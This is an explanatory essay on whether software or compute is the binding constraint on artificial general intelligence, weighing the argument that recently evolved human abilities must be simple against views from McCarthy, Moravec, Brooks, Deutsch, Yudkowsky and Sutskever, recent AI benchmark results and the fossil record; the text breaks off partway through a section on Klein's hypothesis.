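# Software or hardware as the limit on artificial general intelligence, and how much of human intelligence is recent

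## What it means for software or hardware to be the binding constraint

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches or exceeds people in virtually all cognitive tasks. Building one requires computing power and knowing what to run on it, and researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about which of the two is in short supply. Some argue from evolution that the abilities separating humans from other apes appeared recently and rest on a few principles, so building a machine equivalent depends on new insight, and faster chips would do little to speed it up. Others answer that intelligence comes from scale, accumulated knowledge or very long evolutionary preparation, and that finding good ideas itself takes a lot of computing.

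Whether hardware or software is the binding constraint affects how much progress towards AGI to expect from current spending on AI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. If computing power is the constraint, spending on that scale should bring AGI closer at a fairly steady rate. If progress depends instead on a missing idea, the same spending may achieve much less, and the idea could come from anywhere, possibly from a small group with modest computers.

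### AGI, software, data and compute

Definitions of AGI differ, and the choice of definition affects the argument about software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces one definition to 1997, which required rivalling the human brain "in complexity and speed". OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Google (2025) describes AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, sets the bar at inventing new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did, and is quite confident that such a machine needs important new ideas. He is less sure that they are needed to pass a forecasting site's easier test of parity with humans. He thinks a much bigger language model (a program trained to predict text) might pass that test by something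 like brute force.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, defines AGI differently. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a human being is not an AGI if the term means already having every skill, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning instead. The system he has in mind is more like a brilliant 15-year-old who could learn any job but hasn't learned one yet. Such a machine needs an excellent learning method but rather little learned content, meaning acquired knowledge and skills. A machine that can do every job on the day of its release also needs a great deal of learned content. Anyone who adopts Sutskever's definition will therefore tend to find software the more important input.

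Software here means the architecture of an AI system (how its parts connect), its learning method and its training procedure. Data (the text, images and practice tasks the system learns from) is a separate input, but Epoch AI counts better data as software progress. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, models only software and computing power, leaving out data. The distinction matters because if most recent progress came from better data, a shortage of "software" in Epoch AI's sense could be a shortage of good material to learn from, which a new principle would not fix.

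Compute is the number of arithmetic operations available. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Running an AI takes a certain number of FLOP/s for as long as it works. Training, which sets the values inside the system from data, takes a total number of FLOP. Research also takes compute, because developers test ideas in experiments before they commit to a big training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. The estimated share for final runs was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. Experiments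 leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so research probably accounts for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

A system can take little compute to run and a lot to train, or the reverse. Byrnes points out that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower for human brains than for language models, and he has no great explanation for it. The question "Is there enough compute for AGI?" can therefore have opposite answers for training and for running.

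### Two toy models

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage holds back the result: more of it helps, and more of the others helps little. The simplest way to picture this for AI is to let capability equal the smaller of two numbers, the level that existing software could support and the level that existing compute could support:

capability = min(software, compute)

Suppose AGI requires a capability of 100, software supports 40 and compute supports 70. Capability is then 40, the lower of the two. Doubling the compute leaves it at 40. Doubling the software raises it to 70, at which point compute becomes the binding constraint and further software work no longer increases capability.

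*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), which summarises a talk with Carl Shulman, explains why it matters whether hardware or software arrives last. If hardware is last, the first AGI will use about as much compute as its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. If software is last, computers will have kept improving after they became powerful enough for AGI. Whoever finds the missing program will then have a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power than AGI needs, and can run many copies or very fast ones at once. Sandberg concluded that a late AGI would arrive suddenly.

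In the other toy model the two inputs multiply. Davidson uses this form, and so does much of the recent literature:

effective compute = software efficiency × training compute

Software efficiency compares the training compute that different methods need to reach the same capability. The methods of a reference year have an efficiency of 1, and later methods that need a tenth of the compute have an efficiency of 10. Suppose AGI needs 10²⁹ effective FLOP (compute multiplied by software efficiency), and the largest training run supplies 10²⁷ at efficiency 1. A hundredfold increase in either compute or software efficiency would close the gap, as would a tenfold increase in each. Neither is strictly the binding constraint, because doubling either one helps equally. The question is then which one is harder to raise, and that depends on how fast and how far each can grow.

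Davidson splits the compute term again, into operations per dollar and dollars spent, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of three rates. In his rough projection from 2023, before any help from AI in the research, effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 powers of ten a year, slowing to about 0.4 once the largest run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's AI chips. The hundredfold gap would close in just under three years at the faster pace and in five at the slower one. The effect of software alone is much less certain. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of its yearly gain range from 1.1 times to 300 times, which would close the gap in 48 years or in less than one.

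Multiplying the two inputs is convenient, but the figure of 10²⁹ makes sense only if some amount of compute would be enough with the reference year's methods. Many people in this debate would reject that assumption. Davidson explicitly assumes that experts with the ideas of 2020, a sufficiently enormous amount of compute and two to five years to experiment with it could have trained AGI. If the old methods lack something that no amount of compute can supply, no such figure exists, and the model in which the smaller input sets the limit describes the situation better.

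Software efficiency may also change with the amount of hardware used. Some software improvements, called scale-dependent innovations, bring larger benefits as training compute grows. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the advantage of the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, over an older design rose from about 6 times to 26 times as training compute increased thirtyfold. A laboratory that only bought more chips would then appear to have made software progress, even without a new idea. Economists would compare real cases with the two toy models using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when only the smaller input counts and one when the inputs multiply. Real cases can fall between these values or above one, and where AI research falls is still disputed.

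### McCarthy and the computers of thirty years ago

The disagreement predates these terms. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) acknowledged that the computers of their day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have."

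John McCarthy held much the same view half a century later. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, an article for general readers, McCarthy (2007) wrote that some people think much faster computers are required, as well as new ideas, for computers to be intelligent. He thought the computers of 30 years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them." Those would be machines of the late 1970s, or older ones if the sentence comes from an earlier version of the article.

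He gives no estimate of what intelligence would require, so the remark is little more than an expert's judgement. He does argue, as a general principle, that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as people, its designers have failed to understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. His example is chess, where programs had reached grandmaster level by examining vast numbers of positions. He puts the speed needed to beat a world champion by brute force at 200 million positions a second.

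The example is awkward for him, though. It does show that chess programmers lacked understanding. It also shows that they won anyway, because compute made up for what they did not understand, which is how the multiplying model behaves. McCarthy had a better case in Go, where programs of the time played very badly despite considerable effort. (They have since beaten the best human players.)

His remark also concerns only running a program. He imagined people writing most of it, and although he expected a machine that learns like a child to work eventually, his answer does not include the resources needed to train one or to find out how.

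Other researchers reasoned from the hardware. Moravec (1998), in *When will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, forecast that affordable machines would match the brain by the 2020s. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the argument behind such forecasts: processing power beyond that of the brain will become cheap within several decades; once it does, the software will probably follow within two more; so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The conclusion depends on the second step, which Sandberg thought weak because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and machine intelligence had improved far less. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights, which ten thousand people working for one year would probably not reach sooner than a thousand people working for ten. He was writing before the neural-network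 boom of the 2010s, so his evidence does not cover the most important period.

### Three claims that people run together

"Software is the constraint" can mean that present computers could run AGI if somebody knew how, which we can call the running claim. McCarthy made this claim, and Byrnes holds a modern version of it. He thinks there is a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would suffice for human-level AGI at human speed. The claim is that a suitable program exists, even if nobody has found it, just as an unproved theorem may have a short proof. It doesn't imply anything about how much compute it would take to train or discover the program.

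The methods claim is that present methods would never reach AGI, however much compute they were given. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, came close to this claim in early 2025 when he said that scaling up language models would not by itself produce human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, described by TechSpot, found that 76% of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that more compute and data for current models would lead to AGI. "Unlikely" is weaker than "never", since a respondent could think that an enormous amount of compute would be enough but that nobody will ever build that much. The answers are also almost two years old and concern the models of that time. Davidson's framework depends on the methods claim being false.

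The ideas claim is that research is short of ideas, not experiments. Sutskever told Patel that there are now more companies than ideas, and that past breakthroughs took little hardware. He cited AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012, which used two graphics chips, and the 2017 paper on the Transformer, in which no single experiment used more than 64. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and asked how a laboratory with fifty ideas would know which one was the next Transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but held that proving a new idea does not take the largest computers. He conceded that building the very best system probably does.

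Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A person who follows Davidson, and so rejects the methods claim, can still believe that a far more efficient AGI would fit on a gaming PC. The people McCarthy mentioned, who thought AGI needed both new ideas and much faster computers, accepted something like the methods claim and rejected the running claim. Sutskever himself says that human neurons may do more computing than people think. If so, AGI could need both a new idea and more powerful machines to run it, and only part of his position would be right.

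The most confusing combination is to accept the methods claim but not the ideas claim. On this view, AGI needs a new method, and finding it takes thousands of large experiments. Compute is then the binding constraint, even though the missing piece is software. So even if AGI needs a new algorithm, more chips could still bring it sooner.

### Where recent evolution comes in

The recency argument is meant to support the case for software with evidence from biology. According to this argument, distinctively human abilities evolved in little time. Evolution accumulates small inherited changes and cannot build many new mechanisms that quickly, so those abilities need few new mechanisms. A design that adds only a few mechanisms has a short description, so the search space, the set of possible designs that engineers must go through, is small enough that they could find the design through insight.

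Sutskever argues from skills rather than fossils. People see and move very well, but their ancestors needed to do both for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have built in a lot of help. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that. He reasons that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, they probably have a better general method of learning, which suggests to him that there is some principle machine learning could use.

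Even if every step holds, the conclusion does not by itself establish the three claims about software. A small difference between apes and humans supports the methods claim only if current AI lacks that difference. It supports the running claim only when combined with an estimate of the computing done by the part of the brain that humans share with apes. It supports the ideas claim only if a short design is also easy to find.

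The recent evolution of human intelligence can also be read as evidence that hardware is the constraint. Human brains are larger than those of other apes, as well as more capable. If size was most of what evolution changed in that short time, an old design became a human one mainly by getting more compute.

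## The argument that recently evolved abilities are simple

People usually state the recency argument in a sentence or two, which makes it look like a single step from biology to engineering. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The abilities that set people apart from other apes, such as language, mathematics and science, appeared recently by evolutionary standards.
2. Evolution can build only a few new mechanisms in so short a time.
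3. Those few mechanisms, added to a brain much like an ape's, made the difference.
4. Engineers can build the ape-like base too, or can do without it.
5. Engineers can find the few mechanisms that remain.

If all five premises hold, AGI needs only a few more ideas. Premises 1 to 3 are biological claims that compare people with apes. Engineers don't start with an ape's brain, so these three premises could all be true while AGI was still a long way off. Premise 4 has to connect the biology to engineering. People who use the argument either disagree about premise 4 or leave it out, which explains much of the difference in their conclusions.

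### Brooks and Moravec: the old abilities are the hard ones

The best-known timeline comes from Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he objected to the usual AI of the day, in which a program reasoned over symbols and somebody else had to connect the symbols to cameras and motors. Brooks thought the history of life showed that AI researchers should have started with perception and movement. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. People invented farming 19,000 years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, and expert knowledge goes back only a few centuries. (His better-known paper *Intelligence without Representation*, from 1991, dates farming to 10,000 years ago, closer to the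 usual date.) Humans have therefore existed for less than a tenth of one percent of the history of life, and for about half a percent of the time since the first vertebrates.

Brooks inferred that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available." By that essence he meant moving around in a changing environment and sensing it well enough to survive and reproduce. He thought reason would be easy to add to a creature that could already do this, not that it would be easy to build from nothing. He therefore needs premises 1 to 3 and the demanding form of premise 4, in which engineers must actually build the base.

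His group's robots followed this plan. Each had a stack of layers, and each layer connected sensing directly to action. The engineers added new layers on top without changing the ones that already worked. Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, had layers for standing up, for walking blindly, for adjusting to rough ground by measuring forces on its legs, and eventually for following people by their body heat. The design loosely applies premise 3 as an engineering method. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes a description of such layering as "a very approximate hand waving model of evolution", with the warning that new layers may interfere with old ones.

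Brooks considered another reading of the same timeline: symbols may have been the key invention, with everything after them coming quickly. AI researchers could then skip the early stages and begin with symbols. He rejected this reading because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his. That is reasonable evidence about how to build a robot that can move around a room, but it has little bearing on whether a machine could do mathematics without first being able to do that.

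The robots also raise a problem for Brooks's use of time as a measure of difficulty. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects. Squirt, a 50-gram robot from the same laboratory, hid in dark corners and came out towards noises after they had stopped, and its whole control program fitted into 1,300 bytes. Brooks could fairly say that Squirt resembled an insect only superficially. Still, much of those three billion years must have gone into evolving the chemistry of cells, which robot builders don't have to recreate, and the timeline doesn't show how much went into anything like intelligence.

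Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose hardware forecasts were discussed earlier, drew the same lesson about which abilities are hard. In his book *Mind Children* (1988) he called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". In his view it is a thin layer over sensory and motor knowledge that took a billion years to build up, and it seems difficult only because people have not yet become good at it. He noticed that tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic and board games, are fairly easy for machines, while seeing, grasping and walking as well as a small child are very difficult for them. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox.

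Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot* compares people and computers at arithmetic. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of π by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months of testing. Moravec judged the average computers of the time to be a million times more powerful than people in arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess and theorem proving, and far behind them in perception and control of movement.

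Moravec differed from Brooks about what to do next. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which stands for the rest of the mind. People have to concentrate hard to calm the pool before they can produce the ripples, whereas a machine can do without the pool. He therefore thought engineers could bypass the ape-like base for calculation and similar step-by-step thinking, but not for perception and movement, which he expected greater computing power to make possible. *The Universal Robot* extrapolates from the human retina to ten trillion operations a second for a whole brain, as much as ten thousand Cray supercomputers of the period. Moravec thus based a forecast about hardware on the recent origin of reasoning, while Brooks, who ran his robots on very modest chips, took it as a reason to change the design.

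### Deutsch: perhaps a single idea

In an abridged essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), David Deutsch, a physicist known for founding the theory of quantum computing, drew a much bolder conclusion. He wrote that research on AGI had made no progress at all in six decades. He argued that AGI must still be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process, including those in a brain. In his view, researchers were failing because they had not understood what they were trying to build. Deutsch thought people were special because they can create new explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses. He regarded this ability as different in kind from anything that other programs do, so he thought the obstacle lay in philosophy, not in computer science or the study of the brain.

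His last step is a genetic version of the recency argument. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively tiny number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concluded that the answer can't be all that difficult, and that a single idea may be all that is missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever."

Deutsch does not need to know how fast evolution works, because he argues directly from the number of differences. But he relies heavily on premise 3, since the few genetic changes must contain the design of the human abilities, not just trigger them. He also needs premise 4, which the essay does not discuss. His closing remark shows that premise 5 is not trivial either, because a design can be short and still take a very long time to find.

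In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, published seven years later, Deutsch (2019) complicates the first premise by arguing that creative thinking is older than our species. Earlier humans already made clothes and campfires using knowledge that was not in their genes, and their children learned these skills by imitation. Someone copying a fire-maker has to work out why the fire-maker cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers kindling to put in it. Deutsch takes that to be the same process of guessing and correcting that scientists use. Almost nothing then changed for hundreds of thousands of years. In a typical generation nobody benefited from an innovation, so he concludes that the benefits of preserving existing knowledge, not those of innovating, drove the evolution of the brain.

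Deutsch explains the long standstill by saying that prehistoric societies ruthlessly suppressed new ideas, but he offers little archaeological evidence for this. The more modest point, that an ability can be far older than its best-known use, doesn't depend on his explanation. Farming, writing and expert knowledge, the last three entries on the timeline in Brooks, are things people did with their brains. Children from societies without writing learn to read when somebody teaches them, so reading can't have required a new inherited mechanism in the last 5,000 years. This supports the recency argument in that mathematics and writing apparently required no further evolution, but it also weakens the argument, because whatever makes them possible had much longer to evolve than one would infer from the dates of farming and writing.

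### Yudkowsky: too long for a bigger brain alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, draws the opposite conclusion from the same few million years of evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that evolution would have produced humans much sooner if all it had to do was enlarge the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with an ape-sized brain. He concludes that most of the difference lies in better algorithms.

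So he treats about five million years as a long time, whereas the recency argument depends on its being short. The two can be compatible if the period was long enough to resize an organ but too short to assemble many new parts, which depends on how many parts could have evolved in that time. In an earlier imaginary dialogue, *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), one speaker says that natural selection needs hundreds of thousands of years to produce an intricate new adaptation. At 200,000 to 500,000 years each, 10 to 25 could evolve one after another in five million years, and more if several evolved at once. This is a rough estimate based on a passing remark, but it suggests that "few" in premise 2 could mean 25 new mechanisms, which is a small number compared with everything else in a brain but a large one for a research programme that hopes to find them by insight.

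The other speaker in the dialogue, a sceptic, says that chimpanzees share 95% of the human genome and so ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. They plainly aren't, and the first speaker suggests several reasons why. Small advantages in learning might compound as a child grows up. A slightly better ability to form abstractions might let a mind skip huge numbers of bad options. Or chimpanzees might lack a single crucial part, just as one missing part can keep a machine from flying. Any of these would fit premise 3. Another suggestion, which would not fit premise 2, is that human ancestors may have begun a series of many changes, each making the next more useful, and chimpanzees never did. Yudkowsky leaves the question open. His argument requires the change to have been mostly in algorithms, but not to have been a single principle.

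He also warns against using human achievements to measure what a single brain can do. There are many more people than chimpanzees, and people are far better at passing on knowledge. Crediting part of the Moon landing to population size and writing leaves less of it to credit to improved brains. Premise 3 may therefore credit a few mechanisms with achievements that came partly from accumulated culture.

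Evolutionary psychologists tend to dispute premise 2 more directly. John Tooby, a founder of the field, argues in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2023) that evolution gave the human mind many powerful tricks and heuristics, and that anyone who wants to build a human-like machine should first map these evolved programs. If many of the tricks appeared after the split from chimpanzees, premise 2 is false. If most are older, premise 2 may be true, but the ape-like base is then a large collection of special-purpose programs, which makes premise 4 harder to satisfy.

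### Nobody knew how to build a chimpanzee

Readers of the forum LessWrong made this reply to Deutsch in a discussion titled *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. Suppose intelligence needs four mechanisms, and chimpanzees have three of them while humans have all four. The two species then differ by only one mechanism, but a machine with none of them lacks all four, and adding the one that chimpanzees lack would not make it intelligent. Because the genetic distance is small, someone who wanted a smarter chimpanzee might have to change few genes, but nobody had a machine at the level of a chimpanzee to start from.

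The objection can be put as a sum:

mechanisms missing from the machine = human additions it lacks + ape mechanisms it lacks

The recency argument limits only the number of human additions, and there could be any number of ape mechanisms. In the example, a machine with none of these mechanisms still needs 1 + 3 = 4, one human addition and three ape mechanisms. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that AI systems already had what separates people from apes but lacked what apes have, which would make the sum 0 + 3. In that case, the missing idea would not be found in the difference between humans and chimpanzees, even if all the argument's assumptions about biology were correct.

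Deutsch has a possible answer, because he thinks apes learn useful behaviour from each other without understanding what it is for. If creating explanations is different in kind from that, perhaps it doesn't depend on the ape mechanisms at all, and the second term of the sum drops out. This is consistent, but he would have to show that explanatory thought can run without the memory, perception and motivation that people share with apes, and he doesn't try to show this in either essay.

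Another objection is that some of the information that shapes the brain may lie outside the child's own genes. A mother's body might control how genes act in the developing brain, but human DNA built the mother too. Culture is a more plausible outside source, although children who grew up in severe isolation have still learned crafts and some language, which no chimpanzee matches. Such cases are few, and the neglect makes them hard to interpret.

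The complaint about chimpanzees was strongest when computers could beat people at chess and quiz shows but could not do what any dog does. Machines have since gained many more abilities, but it is still an open question whether they did so by acquiring the base of abilities that humans share with other apes or without it.

### What chimpanzees may have lost

The comparison also relies on living chimpanzees having similar abilities to the ancestor they share with us. Perhaps that ancestor was already unusually clever, and chimpanzees later lost abilities that the human line kept. Evolution would then have had more than five million years to build abilities that now look recent and uniquely human, and premise 1 would be wrong.

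Chimpanzees losing abilities that our common ancestor had is unlikely to be the main explanation, because gorillas, orangutans and bonobos don't have language or mathematics either. A single gain in the human line would explain this pattern. If the common ancestor had these abilities, there must have been at least one gain and one loss, and more losses if the abilities are older than the gorilla or orangutan branches. Chimpanzees have also probably changed relatively little since the split. Archaeologists have not found advanced tools from before the split, which would be evidence of a clever ancestor, although wooden tools would have rotted long ago. A partial loss, such as the loss of some aid to planning, is harder to rule out.

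Counting the genetic differences between species can also be badly misleading about how complex an ability is. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans can't, because the gene for the last enzyme in the process is broken. Comparing humans with mice on this point would reveal a single broken gene and very little about how many steps it takes to make vitamin C. Similarly, a small change in DNA might add an ability by switching on or enlarging a mechanism that was nearly complete in apes. The difference between the genomes would then include the last step but not the design of the mechanism. This is a serious problem for Deutsch, who needs the information to be in the differences, but Brooks could readily accept it, since he thinks most of the design is old.

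### The order in which machines gained abilities

The history of AI is a rough test of whether recently evolved abilities are simple for engineers as well as for evolution. If they are, Moravec would expect machines to master abstract reasoning before perception and manual skill, while Brooks would expect reasoning to come quickly, but only after machines could cope with the physical world.

The mathematical results of 2026 favour Moravec. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). The best score when the tier was launched in July 2025 had been about 5%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. In November, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers.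 Neither result required machines that could move around in the world. A defender of Brooks might fairly reply that the models acquired their grounding second-hand, from text written by people with bodies, but this reply abandons Brooks's practical advice to build the physical layers first.

AI progressed more slowly on whole pieces of office and studio work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects, including animation, architecture and game design, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and two other leading models scored about 21%. Even the best model therefore fell below a professional's standard on more than half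 the projects. The work doesn't require hands, and only some of it requires visual judgment, which is an old ability. But it also requires an agent to interpret a client's wishes and keep a long job consistent, so the score doesn't isolate any one ability.

In 2025, tidying a kitchen, which most adults can do, was further from automation than mathematics that is too hard for most adults. In July of that year, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In October, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household robot, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. Machines could already do some physical work outside the laboratory, as driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. Robots may have narrowed the gap since.

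Over a longer period the order fits less well. Computers passed people at arithmetic in the 1940s and beat the world chess champion in 1997. The breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012, long before machines could hold a good conversation or prove an important open conjecture, even though vision is hundreds of millions of years old and language is probably very young. Theorem proving also fits Moravec's argument poorly. *The Universal Robot* put computers about level with people in narrow areas of it, but they took another three decades or more to reach the Riemann hypothesis. Evolutionary age correctly predicts that arithmetic would come early and housework late, but it does rather badly at predicting the order of the abilities in between.

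Deutsch thinks AGI research is missing an idea. He wrote in 2019 that researchers who want an AGI will have to give up defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it. Developers have trained mathematical systems partly this way, and the systems have produced new mathematics. Deutsch can reply that solving a problem is different from choosing one. *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, in The Decoder, reports that he accepted a test proposed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, in which a future GPT-8 would solve quantum gravity and explain why it picked that problem and how it reached the solution. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis resembles only the solving part, since a mathematician posed the problem in 1859. The results of 2026 don't refute Deutsch's view, but he can no longer support it by saying that the field has made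 no progress.

### Text, checkable answers and money

AI may have advanced further in mathematics than in housework because more of mathematics is written down, regardless of which is simpler. People have recorded an enormous amount of mathematics, including the steps, but hardly anyone has written down how to keep their balance or hold an egg, and most people couldn't if they tried. Systems that learn from text would therefore acquire the written skills first.

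This explanation is hard to separate from recency, because the two have a common cause. If evolution prepared people for seeing but not for mathematics, as Sutskever supposes, then people have to teach each other mathematics, and so they write textbooks. Evolutionary age could then predict what machines learn first even if recent abilities were not simple. Of the alternative explanations, this one does the most damage to the use of Moravec's paradox as evidence of a short design.

 

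Text can't be the whole explanation, though. Programmers wrote the early arithmetic and chess programs by hand, and those programs didn't learn from text. People have also written a lot about cooking, but robots haven't learned to use a knife from it.

The ease of checking answers explains some of what the availability of text does not. Software can test a sum or a formal proof almost at once, so a system can make a huge number of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Chess has the same advantage. Deutsch describes chess programs as searching a finite tree of moves for a fixed goal, and credits every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design to narrowing the search towards promising branches. Work for a freelance client has no such test, so a person has to judge the result. That difference would account for the gap between FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index. Evolutionary age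 can't easily explain the gap, because research mathematics and commercial animation are both very new. The two scores measure different things, so the comparison is only suggestive. Robotics is an intermediate case. It is easy to see whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf, but each attempt is slow and may break the cup.

Unequal investment also complicates the comparison between old and new abilities. AI companies have spent vast sums on systems for text, code and mathematics, partly because these sell and partly because they help with the companies' own research. The robots in Brooks used far less computing power. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry each had a control program that fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates, and Herbert, which collected empty soda cans, used 24 slow processors. Nobody has compared old and new abilities with equal computing power and equal effort. Success also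 attracts spending, so it is difficult to say how much of the lead in mathematics came from investment.

Simplicity could still be part of the explanation, since a task with fixed rules and instant checking is simple in one sense. But the recency argument depends on the simplicity of the mechanism that evolved in human brains, not of the task. If machines reached research mathematics through written knowledge and automatic checking, they bypassed the ape-like base, as Moravec thought they could for calculation. That supports premise 4 but makes premises 1 to 3 less relevant, because a system built this way need not contain whatever evolution added to the ape brain. This approach seems to help least with manual skill, for which engineers may still have to build the old base, and Moravec expected that to take a great deal of computing power.

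## When human abilities appeared and how much the genome changed

The first two premises of the recency argument are that distinctively human abilities appeared recently and that evolution can build only a few new mechanisms in so short a time. Fossils and stone tools provide evidence about when the abilities appeared. Evolution had about 50,000 years to produce them on one account and about six million on another. The second premise depends on how much the genome changed and how quickly natural selection can add useful information to it. Estimates of how much selection could have added in six million years differ by a factor of several hundred.

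### From the split with chimpanzees to shell beads

The human line separated from that of chimpanzees between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, according to Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, who assembled nearly gapless genomes of six other ape species. These are the main events since then, with rounded brain volumes:

| Years ago | Event | Typical brain volume |
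|---|---|---|
| 5.5 to 6.3 million | Split from chimpanzees | Probably about 400 cm³, as in chimpanzees today |
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools, at Lomekwi in Kenya | 450 cm³ |
| 1.9 million | *Homo erectus* | 600 to 900 cm³ |
| 1 million | Ash and burnt bone in Wonderwerk Cave, South Africa | 950 cm³ |
| 600,000 | Stone tools become much more complex | 1,200 cm³ |
| 300,000 | Oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens*, at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco | 1,400 cm³ |
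| 140,000 to 76,000 | Shell beads in Morocco and South Africa | 1,400 cm³ |
| 40,000 | Cave art and carved figures in Europe | 1,400 cm³ |

Human brains today average about 1,350 cm³, about three and a half times the chimpanzee average. Nearly all of this growth happened in the last two and a half million years. For more than half of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, our ancestors' brains were only slightly larger than an ape's.

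Toolmaking may have begun earlier than the oldest stone tools found so far. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) estimates from the dates of known sites that deliberate stone flaking began about 3.9 million years ago. The earliest members of the human line probably used tools at least as well as chimpanzees do, without leaving anything an archaeologist would recognise. Once toolmaking had started, it seems to have continued. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap between early African sites long enough to suggest that people had lost the knowledge and had to reinvent it.

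For most of that time the tools barely improved. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, counted the steps needed to make each kind of tool and compared them with what other primates, untrained people and random flaking can produce. Until about 600,000 years ago the tools took at most seven steps, little more than the comparison cases. After that some took as many as 18. They infer that cumulative culture had begun, with each generation adding to what it learned from the last until people made things that no one could invent alone.

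Other evidence roughly agrees with that date. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest signs of cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. Its examples include stone points glued to wooden shafts, which are very hard to learn to make just by watching. Hearths and regular use of fire date from the same period, as SciTechDaily reports, and cumulative culture may have begun before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. It could be much older than 600,000 years, because knowledge of plants or rope-making, even if built up over generations, would have left very little behind.

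At 25 years per generation, six million years is 240,000 generations and 600,000 years is 24,000. The strongest versions of the recency argument rely on a much shorter period.

### The dispute over a sudden revolution

Scientific American's *Rise of the Modern Mind* describes the traditional picture, in which people made simple chipped stones for most of prehistory, until an explosion of cave art, burial goods and complex tools more than 30,000 years ago. Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford, proposed that a genetic mutation about 50,000 years ago reorganised the brain, perhaps by making fully modern language possible. People with more or less modern skeletons had already lived in Africa for well over 100,000 years, so the change would not have been visible in the skull. Klein's hypothesis would suit the recency argument well, since it allows only 2,000 generations and requires perhaps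 one new mechanism.

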